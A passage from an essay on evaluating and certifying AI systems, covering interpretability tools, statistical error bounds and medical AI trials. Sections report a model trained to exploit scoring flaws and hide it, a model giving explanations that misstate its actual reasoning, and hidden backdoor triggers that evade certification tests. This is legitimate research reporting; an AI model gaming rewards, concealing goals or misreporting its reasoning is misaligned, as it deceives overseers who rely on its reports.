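The autoencoder is itself a small network. It expands the activations h into a longer list of feature values f, then uses f to calculate a reconstruction ĥ of the original activations. A typical training procedure minimises

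‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

where the feature values cannot be negative. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises large feature values, so that only a few features are active at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Neither term measures whether the features are the concepts the network uses.

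In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew which features the autoencoders should recover. Three of four leading sparse autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of these features, while reproducing about 71 per cent of the variation in the data.

*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tests whether dictionary features help with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to the language model Gemma 2 9B. The team trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 more from other collections, where the harmful requests were disguised in ways that did not appear in the training set. An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on these new prompts.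 Probes with five or more dictionary features were almost perfect on familiar prompts but did worse than the ordinary probe on the new ones. The team had expected a probe limited to a few features to do better on new prompts, because it would have less chance to learn accidental patterns.

The dictionary did help the team find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless training prompts responded to question marks, and the team noticed that only the harmless prompts included questions. A probe could have learned to detect questions instead of harm. They removed such differences and trained all the probes on the cleaned data, so the ordinary probe benefited too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also used features to find accidental patterns and poor data, but they got similar results with simpler methods.

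Smith and colleagues shifted their effort to other research, though they said dictionaries still have uses. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disputed part of their reasoning in a published exchange. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that handle new prompts better, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether the features are accurate. He thought interpretability would be most valuable where developers can't collect data that separates a good cue from a bad one. For example, if an accidental cue matches the right answer in all the available data, someone who can identify the cue inside the network might remove it directly. Marks's objection to a general verdict on dictionaries is reasonable, but the simpler probe still did better at predicting or detecting failures.

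### Tracing a computation

A dictionary lists features without showing how they combine to produce an output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from the AI company Anthropic for tracing how features combine on one prompt. The researchers first train a replacement for part of the model, in which millions of features, few of them active at once, imitate the layers of ordinary neurons. For the chosen prompt, they add correction terms so that the replacement gives exactly the original's output, and they fix the attention patterns at the original's values. Each feature's influence on a later one is then its activation times a weight, and these influences can be added together. Software draws the result as a graph and removes the weaker parts, which typically cuts the number of points tenfold and the share of behaviour explained by a fifth. Finally, the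 researchers label the remaining features and test their explanation by suppressing or boosting those features in the original model.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a current Anthropic product. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the answer changed to Sacramento. They successfully predicted how an altered network would behave, which is easier than predicting how a model will respond to new questions from users.

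The tracing also suggested how some invented facts arise. Features linked to "can't answer" are active by default in conversations, and features for familiar people suppress them. Asked for a paper by the well-known researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name had partly activated the features for familiar people, and when the researchers suppressed these strongly enough, the model declined to answer. This mechanism implies that errors should be common for people whose names the model recognizes but whose work it doesn't know well. This gives testers a useful hint but no error rate, and Lindsey and colleagues did not test the prediction on a fresh sample of names.

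They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published selected successes. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small part of the computation. Without the correction terms, the largest replacement for a smaller test model predicted the same next text fragment as that model on only half of a set of test prompts. The correction terms make the outputs match by construction, but the replacement may still compute them differently. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, it also can't explain why the model drew on one part of the prompt rather than another.

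An auditor checking a model before release would want to know whether such tools can reveal a problem that doesn't show in ordinary conversations. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that their coworkers had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in an automatic scoring system and to keep quiet about it. A feature for those flaws was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. One of the model's unwanted habits was adding a verse about the poem to a finished poem. Suppressing this feature and related ones cut the probability of that from about 48 to 12 per cent. The researchers knew roughly what to look for, so the result shows that the tools can help to confirm a suspicion, which is easier than finding a problem without one.

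### A model's account of its own reasoning

A language model's explanation of its answer may not match the computation that produced the answer, although asking for an explanation is much easier than examining the model's internals. The model generates the explanation as it does any other text, one probable fragment at a time, and nothing in that process requires the explanation to be accurate. Training that rewards convincing explanations may also favour plausible ones over accurate ones.

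Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's written accounts of its own reasoning were sometimes accurate and sometimes not. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64, the traced computation matched the written steps. The model could not compute the cosine of 23423, and in one case it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. In another case, the problem involved multiplying that cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, which leads to 4, but the true value is about 0.76. The tracing showed that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer, although its written steps ran forwards like a normal calculation.

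When researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the network's written reasoning changed to reach the new one. This confirmed that the suggestion influenced the result even though the explanation left it out. Anyone can run the same check without access to the network's internals.

A model's stated confidence can also be a poor guide. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues prompted their six models to estimate how likely they were to answer each question correctly. On trivia, these estimates had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.64, well below the probes. But on simple arithmetic, the largest model's estimates reached 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the probe. Stated confidence therefore carries some information, but it needs to be checked against results for each kind of task.

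### Could explanations support a certificate?

Optimists expect interpretability to become part of certification as the tools improve. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that it could reveal faulty reasoning behind correct outputs and warn of failures before they happen. They say its claims must be falsifiable and reproducible, and must predict new behaviour. Many current claims don't meet these conditions. For example, if a neuron in a translation model responds to doctors, and every doctor in the examples is male, the neuron might represent either the profession or the gender. Only examples that separate the two can show which. Explanations can therefore be underspecified, just as networks can.

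Shakhovska and colleagues make the strongest claim for the need to examine a model's internals. Their proof uses two models that are identical except that the second gives weight to an input v. Because v is always zero during certification, the models' outputs match on every test case. In use, v sometimes equals 1, and the second model fails. The input v could represent a hidden trigger planted by an attacker or a sensor that gives no signal in normal conditions. The models can be told apart by their gradient with respect to v, which is zero in the first and nonzero in the second.

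The proof is correct about what the outputs leave out, but a given explanation tool may still miss the danger. If the second model responds to v only above a threshold, like the softness term in the peach example, the gradient is also zero at every test case. An auditor would have to examine the weights or try inputs with v switched on. Trying those inputs is a behavioural test, though the auditor may have learned from the network's internals that it was worth running.

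This fits the more sceptical position, that interpretability can supplement behavioural testing but not replace it. An explanation can suggest inputs to test, and a probe can flag risky answers for a person to check, but neither can be used alone to estimate how often the system will fail. To get a failure rate for a model with a probe attached, testers still have to choose a cut-off score and count the errors that get past it on a representative sample. A proof based on the network's internals could in principle replace the sample, but it would have to cover the whole computation, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) concedes that developers don't understand how their models do most of what they do.

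Interpretability tools also need access to a model's parameters or activations, but many customers and some regulators can only send inputs and read outputs. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that without this access, certification against hidden triggers would need audits at the developer's premises or a trusted third party that holds the parameters.

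## What does a test of a narrow classifier establish?

Testers can bound a classifier's error rate without access to its parameters. The calculation uses only the number of test cases and the number of errors, so it is the same for a network with billions of parameters as for a page of handwritten rules.

### A test without errors

Suppose a network errs on an unknown share p of the cases in its operating domain. If n cases are drawn randomly and independently from that domain, the network gets them all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 per cent, it has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 cases without a mistake, so passing such a test is weak evidence that p is lower. Its chance of getting through 300 cases is only 4.9 per cent. If a network makes no mistakes in 300 cases, either its true error rate is below about 1 per cent or it passed a test that it had less than a one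 in twenty chance of passing.

The general bound is the error rate at which a clean test would have a probability of exactly 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is very close to 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Cases tested, no errors | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
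|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

To show that a network errs on fewer than one case in a thousand, testers need to test it on about 3,000 cases and find no mistakes. The number of test cases needed is the same whether the network will later process a million cases or a billion.

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, proves that the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate holds for every classifier and every source of cases. The 95 per cent means that the method gives a bound below the true error rate in at most one test in twenty. It is not the probability that this network's true error rate is within the bound.

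Medical researchers use the same formula for drugs. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31 per cent of patients at a common first dose. If seven patients receive an additional protective treatment and none loses any hearing, doctors can conclude with 90 per cent confidence that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31 per cent. That may justify a larger trial, but it doesn't show that the treatment is safe. Carter and Woolson also repeat an older warning that people can become unreasonably optimistic when a diagnostic test misses nobody in a small trial.

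### A test with some errors

Most tests find errors. If the true error rate is p, the probability of exactly k errors in n cases is C(n, k)·pᵏ·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k cases go wrong. Suppose a network makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases. The upper limit of the exact 95 per cent interval is the error rate at which 20 or fewer errors would have a probability of 2.5 per cent, and the lower limit is the rate at which 20 or more would. The interval for the true error rate is about 1.2 to 3.1 per cent. A tester who needs only an upper limit can use a probability of 5 per cent instead of 2.5, which gives a limit of about 2.9 per cent.

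Many researchers use a quicker method, which takes the observed error rate plus or minus two standard deviations. Langford objects that this is misleading when errors are rare. If a test finds no errors, the standard deviation is zero, so the method gives an error rate of zero even if the test had only ten cases.

A network that meets its target can also fail the test. If the target is an error rate below 1 per cent, a network passes a test of 299 cases only if it makes no mistakes. A network with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent passes only 22 per cent of the time. In a test of 3,000 cases, which allows up to 20 errors, the same network passes about 92 per cent of the time. *Available Guardrails* (2026) gives a general formula for the chance of passing, which falls sharply as the true rate approaches the target. Developers can use this formula to estimate before a test how many cases they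 will need.

*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026), on software that silences false alarms in intensive care, distinguishes two ways of missing a target error rate. A result is "model-limited" if the observed error rate is already above the target, and "sample-limited" if the observed rate meets the target but the upper bound doesn't. More test cases can bring the upper bound within the target when a result is sample-limited, but a model-limited result usually calls for a better network.

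### Sensitivity and specificity

A single error rate can be almost useless when one category is rare. If seven of every 1,000 women at a breast screening have cancer, a program that labels every woman cancer-free has an error rate of only 0.7 per cent but detects none of the cancers. Testers therefore report both sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test clears. Many classifiers produce a score and flag everyone above a cut-off, so lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity and reduces specificity.

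Each rate needs its own sample. Only people with the disease provide evidence about sensitivity. To show with 95 per cent confidence that sensitivity is above 99 per cent, testers need a sample of 299 women with cancer, and the network must detect every case. At seven cancers per 1,000 women, they would have to screen about 43,000 women to find that many cases.

Testers can avoid some of this work by recruiting extra patients who are likely to have the disease, provided they report sensitivity and specificity separately. The share of positive results that are correct still depends on how common the disease is. If a classifier has a sensitivity of 87 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent, 73 per cent of the people it flags have the disease when 24 per cent of those tested have it, but only 31 per cent do when 5 per cent of those tested have it.

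The same reasoning applies to groups of people. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, applies the rule of three separately to groups defined by age or gender. If 3,000 patients take part in a clean test and 60 of them are over 85, the bound is 0.1 per cent for all patients but 4.9 per cent for those over 85. Testers can use the other 2,940 patients to lower the second bound only if they assume that the network works equally well for everybody, which is usually what they want to find out.

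### Five conditions

These calculations are valid only if the task is fixed, the right answer is agreed, the sample is representative, the test cases played no part in training, and the system is frozen.

Testers must define the task before the test, because otherwise they can't tell which outputs are errors. Relins and Birks point out that developers of a narrow system already have to define the task and collect examples with correct answers to train the network.

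Competent people must also agree on the right answers, or at least on a procedure for deciding them. The review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* describes a Dutch study of a system that looks for eye disease. The system's sensitivity ranged from 79 to 91 per cent, depending on the grading standard. Testing more patients would have narrowed the margin of error around each figure but could not have shown which standard was right.

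To get a representative sample, testers must draw cases independently from the operating domain. Langford calls this the only unverifiable assumption in the mathematics, and it is easy to break by accident. In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) tested a network that picks out mammograms no radiologist needs to read. One of their collections holds 26,988 images from 5,997 screening visits. Images from one visit show the same woman and come from the same machine, so a network that misreads one is more likely to misread the others. Counting every image as a separate case would make a test with no errors appear about four and a half times as strong as it was. Shafie and colleagues therefore combined the images from each visit into one score and counted each visit as one case when calculating their bound.

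The test cases must also be new to the network and its developers. Nessler and colleagues warn that information can leak through similarities between test and training data, or through what the engineers know about the test. They therefore reject a permanent official test set and want testers to draw fresh cases after training. Leakage can happen even if no engineer looks at the cases. If a company tries 100 networks on 300 cases each, and every network has a true error rate of 1 per cent, about five will probably make no errors. The company could then release one of the five with a false bound on its error rate. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* guards against a similar problem by dividing the permitted 5 per cent chance of a false bound by the number of settings tried.

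Finally, the system in use must be the one that was tested, with the same parameters and cut-off. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a commercial program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the older one to 87.1 per cent. For cancers that appeared between screenings, the two versions did almost equally well, at 44.5 and 45.0 per cent.

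### The IDx-DR trial

A trial of IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, met these conditions unusually well. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and doctors can treat it best when they find it early. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested whether IDx-DR could detect more-than-mild disease without a specialist looking at the pictures. IDx, the system's maker, paid for the trial and employed some of the researchers.

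Between January and July 2017, the researchers enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care practices in the United States. None had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training and took two pictures of each eye. If the system rejected the pictures, the staff tried again, and after three failed attempts they used drops to widen the pupils.

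The right answers came from a separate examination, in which certified photographers took three-dimensional pictures covering more than twice as much of the retina as the system's images, along with a scan of its layers. Three experienced readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without seeing the system's outputs. An outside company locked the software before the trial and denied IDx access to the system and the results until the data were final.

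Among the 819 participants with complete results, IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. The researchers had recruited extra people with high blood sugar during the trial to get enough cases of the disease, and they corrected the specificity for this.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Raw result | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 89.5% (556 of 621) |
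| Main estimate | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% interval | 81.8% to 91.2% | 88.3% to 92.7% |
| Level the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Published goal | 85% | 82.5% |

Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded its goals of 85 per cent sensitivity and 82.5 per cent specificity. Both estimates were above these goals, but the interval for sensitivity extends down to 81.8 per cent, so the true figure could be somewhat below 85. The trial formally rejected only the hypotheses that sensitivity was below 75 per cent and that specificity was below 77.5 per cent. The result is still strong, given that in earlier studies the researchers cite, eye specialists examining patients directly found between 33 and 73 per cent of such cases by the same standard.

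They also checked whether missing data could have changed the outcome. Forty participants had no complete grading from the reading centre. If IDx-DR had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 per cent and its specificity 89.8 per cent, and both would still have passed. The system gave no result for another 33 people because their pictures were too poor, and ten of these had the disease. Whether these cases count as failures depends on whether the practice refers such patients to a specialist, which takes some extra time, or sends them home, which misses the disease in those who have it.

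The task was also limited to detecting diabetic eye disease. Eleven participants had a feature of the optic nerve that can be a sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR did not flag six of them. This was not an error under the trial's specification, but a patient might not know that the test does not check for glaucoma.

A nearly identical version of the system had reached a sensitivity of 97 per cent on laboratory images. Abràmoff and colleagues had expected a lower figure in the trial. In the laboratory, the experts had judged the same pictures as the system, so they could not mark it wrong for missing disease outside the frame. In the trial, novices took the pictures, and the patients were more like those the system would be used on in practice. Most of the system's components look for known signs of the disease, such as small haemorrhages, so its designers understood its general approach better than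 is usual for a neural network, but they still needed the trial to measure the ten-percentage-point drop in sensitivity.

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that it allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the result. Other makers have since run similar trials. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three such studies of a rival system, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients in total. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes AEYE-DS.

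*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports later evidence from a German diabetes hospital, where the system gave a result for only 63.4 per cent of 875 inpatients. Staff could not obtain pictures of 10.5 per cent, and the system rejected the pictures of another 26.1 per cent. In the American trial, it had given a result for 96 per cent of the people with a complete reference grading. But the German staff used no pupil-dilating drops and did not retake rejected pictures, whereas almost a quarter of the American participants had needed drops. The German patients without a result were also older, averaging over 60 compared with 46 for those with one.

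When the German system did give a result, it rated the disease as less severe than the eye doctor did in 4.8 per cent of patients, and as more severe in 41 per cent. These figures can't be compared with the American ones, because they cover four grades of severity instead of a yes or no. For severe disease alone, sensitivity was 94.4 per cent and specificity 90.5 per cent among patients with usable pictures. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they tested the system under different procedures. A clinic that wants the American results has to follow the American procedure, including the drops.

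### The Swedish mammography trial

The IDx-DR trial compared a system with fixed thresholds. A randomised trial can instead compare a way of working that includes AI with current practice, so nobody has to decide in advance what absolute error rate is acceptable. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the first such trial in breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard in Europe. In the other group, a program scored the mammograms and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those with low scores, and two read those with high scores. This reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

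The researchers then waited two years to learn about the cancers that screening had missed. Cancers diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one are called interval cancers. They tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening, and their frequency was the trial's main outcome.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
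| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 80.5% (76.4 to 84.2) | 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) |
| Specificity (95% interval) | 98.5% (98.4 to 98.6) | 98.5% (98.4 to 98.6) |

The raw counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Each group had more than 50,000 women, but the intervals for sensitivity are about eight or nine percentage points wide because they depend on only 420 and 355 cancers. The intervals for specificity are much narrower because they depend on the healthy women, who were far more numerous. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), meaning a gap at least this large would be unlikely if the two methods were equally sensitive.

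The interval-cancer result is less certain. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio is 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with anything from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer cancers per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The trial met the standard the researchers had set beforehand, which was to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent. The 12 per cent reduction that Ecancer reported is the best single estimate, but the trial didn't show that AI reduced these diagnoses at all.

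The gain in sensitivity may also overstate the benefit to women. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Doctors therefore knew of 65 more cancers in that group by the end, though random assignment should have given both groups nearly the same number. Some of this difference may be chance. Later screening would probably have found some of the extra cancers, and a few might never have caused harm. Finding a harmless cancer raises the measured sensitivity but doesn't help the woman. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review, notes that the trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

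Sánchez also argues that researchers should evaluate clinicians and software together, because an accurate program doesn't necessarily make its users more accurate. The Swedish trial did this, so its results apply to moderately or highly experienced radiologists who use an older version (1.7) of one program with one type of mammography machine. Other ways of using AI in screening have produced different results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* considers the trial alongside a study in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and a Korean study in which it assisted a single radiologist. The review calculates an average effect for the three but advises readers not to use it, because the studies addressed different questions. Many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*,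 so they will need to check that their arrangements resemble those in the trial.

### Should testing come before other assurances?

Nessler and colleagues think every assessment of an AI system should start with a statistical test. They want a risk analysis to set the network's minimum performance levels. They consider human oversight, record-keeping and protection against attacks important but secondary. They reason that nobody can calculate in advance what training will produce, so only measurements on the finished network show how well it works. They are especially critical of rules that require balanced training data. Some training examples affect the network more than others, so even perfectly balanced data can produce an unfair network.

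This order of priorities is sensible for a narrow classifier. An overseer who doesn't know how often a system errs can't judge when to overrule it, and good records of a system's development don't make up for missing a third of the cancers. But testing covers only some of the risks. Nessler and colleagues acknowledge that testing on random cases provides little evidence about deliberate attacks, and that changes in the inputs after a test remain an unsolved problem for certification. Detecting very rare failures takes far more cases than most testers can collect.

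A more basic objection is that an average error rate doesn't show who is harmed. Suppose two networks each make wrong decisions about 2 per cent of a bank's customers. The first is wrong equally often for everyone, while the second is wrong about 1 per cent of the majority and 21 per cent of a minority who make up a twentieth of all customers. A test that counts only total errors would score these networks the same, although most people would consider the second much worse. In a milder example from the Swedish trial, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the sensitivity of AI-supported screening was 71.1 per cent for women with extremely dense breasts, compared with 80.5 per cent overall. That was still higher than the 60 per cent sensitivity of ordinary screening for these women.

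Nessler and colleagues would answer that testers can measure fairness like any other property, and that the minimum performance levels should include it. Relins and Birks similarly count it as a strength of narrow systems that testers can break down their error rates by ethnicity, gender or age. This is right in principle, but it requires many more test cases. To show that errors are rarer than one in a thousand in each of 20 separate groups, with 95 per cent confidence in all 20 bounds together, testers need about 6,000 cases without an error from each group. That is 120,000 cases, compared with 3,000 for the overall rate. Testers can at least draw more cases from small or vulnerable groups, then weight the results to estimate the overall rate.

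Few trials come close to this. The IDx-DR trial found no significant effect of race on accuracy, but only 12 of the 819 participants were Asian. Even if the system had been right about all 12, its error rate for Asian patients could have been as high as 22 per cent. The Swedish researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so they can't report separate figures for each group.

Testers also have to think of a group before they can sample from it. If a network fails on people with a particular eye colour or an old model of camera, and nobody has recorded either, those failures show up only in the average error rate. Analysts can search the errors afterwards for a common feature, and the interpretability tools that suggest which inputs to test may help. But if they check enough groups, some will have high error rates by chance, so they need a fresh sample from any suspicious group to estimate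 its true error rate.

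## When do well-tested narrow systems still fail?

A confidence bound on a network's error rate holds only for the population from which the testers drew their cases. Suppose a network misreads 1 per cent of chest X-rays from fixed scanners and 20 per cent of those from portable ones. In a hospital that takes 5 per cent of its X-rays with portable scanners, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20, or about 2 per cent. In a hospital that takes 60 per cent with portable scanners, it is 12.4 per cent. A test at the first hospital could be accurate there and still greatly understate the same network's error rate at the second. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it receives in use.

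### Chest X-rays and hospital marks

Distribution shift harms performance most when a network relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the available data but has little to do with the intended task. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a group of hospitals in Indiana. Labels taken from radiologists' reports recorded pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but only 1.2 per cent of those from NIH and 1.0 per cent of those from Indiana.

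They trained one network on pictures from Mount Sinai and NIH together and tested it on new pictures:

| Test pictures | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network scored higher on the two hospitals' X-rays combined than on either hospital's alone, which would be odd if it only looked for pneumonia. Mount Sinai supplied 91 per cent of the X-rays with pneumonia, and NIH supplied 80 per cent of those without it. Consider all pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without. A program that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without examining any lungs, orders 73 per cent of these pairs correctly. Another 25 per cent of pairs come from a single hospital, so the program ties them and they count as half right, which brings the AUROC to about 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when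 they tried this on their test X-rays.

A network trained to tell the hospitals apart identified more than 99.9 per cent of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays correctly. The metal markers that technicians place in the image to show left or right were a strong clue, but most regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify its source. Painting over the markers would therefore not remove the shortcut.

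The researchers tested whether the pneumonia networks used it by assembling training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. The network trained with a rate of 5 per cent at both hospitals scored 0.739 on new pictures from those hospitals and 0.732 on pictures from Indiana. The network trained with rates of 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH scored 0.899 and 0.641. A developer who tested only at Mount Sinai and NIH would have chosen the second network. Indiana had just 39 pictures with pneumonia, so the difference between the two networks there is uncertain, but the second network's drop in Indiana is far too large to be due to chance.

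A more extreme case arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when several groups trained networks on collections in which all the X-rays with COVID-19 came from one source and all those without it came from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a network the same way, and it lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. They also swapped the left-right markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the uninfected patient and fell about 280-fold for the infected one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect.

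Testing at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by putting a tube in the chest. A network trained to detect collapsed lungs may learn to detect the tubes. It could then score well at many hospitals but miss emergency patients who have no tube yet.

Current X-ray models still have this problem. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to add signs of one disease to X-rays that had shown none. All the existing models tested then gave higher probabilities for other diseases as well. Some of those increases may have been justified, because the generator often added an enlarged heart when the researchers had asked for something else.

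Adding edited NIH pictures to the real ones used in training raised the network's score for fluid in the lungs from 0.766 to 0.901 on new NIH pictures, but only from 0.762 to 0.796 on pictures from Spain. Training on edited pictures, each with only one added disease, also introduced a new error, in which the network tended to underestimate a disease when another was present.

### A sepsis alarm that came late

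Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, which supplies software for patient records, sells a program that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. The first version was a logistic regression, a weighted sum of inputs converted into a probability, so the complexity of neural networks can't explain its failures. Epic developed it with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

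In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of this version on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. The program raised an alarm in 6,971 hospitalisations, but only 843 of these involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, 67 per cent of the total. Only 183 of the cases it caught involved patients who had not received antibiotics in time, for whom an alarm is most useful. Its AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

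The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap mainly to different specifications. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and ignored scores that came after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that mattered less to patients.

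The program's inputs also depended on how doctors worked. The first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so a high score could partly reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis. If doctors elsewhere order antibiotics earlier, later or for other reasons, an order no longer signals the same level of suspicion. The Michigan study can't separate the effect of the definition on the drop from that of the patients or the workflow. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several outside tests, so a good result at one hospital was a poor guide to performance at another.

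Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. To compare the sites, they set the cut-off at each one so that the model caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases they analysed.

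| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off score needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, but a hospital that copied Emory's cut-off of 37 could miss many more cases than Emory does. The analysis also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because the program gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as misses, the share of cases the program caught there falls from 60 per cent to about 42 per cent.

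Practice has only partly improved. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### One threshold and unequal errors

A classifier can also fail some groups much more often than others at a single threshold. British police use face-matching software to compare pictures of unknown people with custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software scores how similar two faces are and can return only the photographs that score above a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this software with pictures of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody photographs. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people whose photograph was in the test database and 3,914 for people whose photograph was not. Any result above the threshold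 in the latter searches was a false match.

| Threshold | Correct person found | False matches, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

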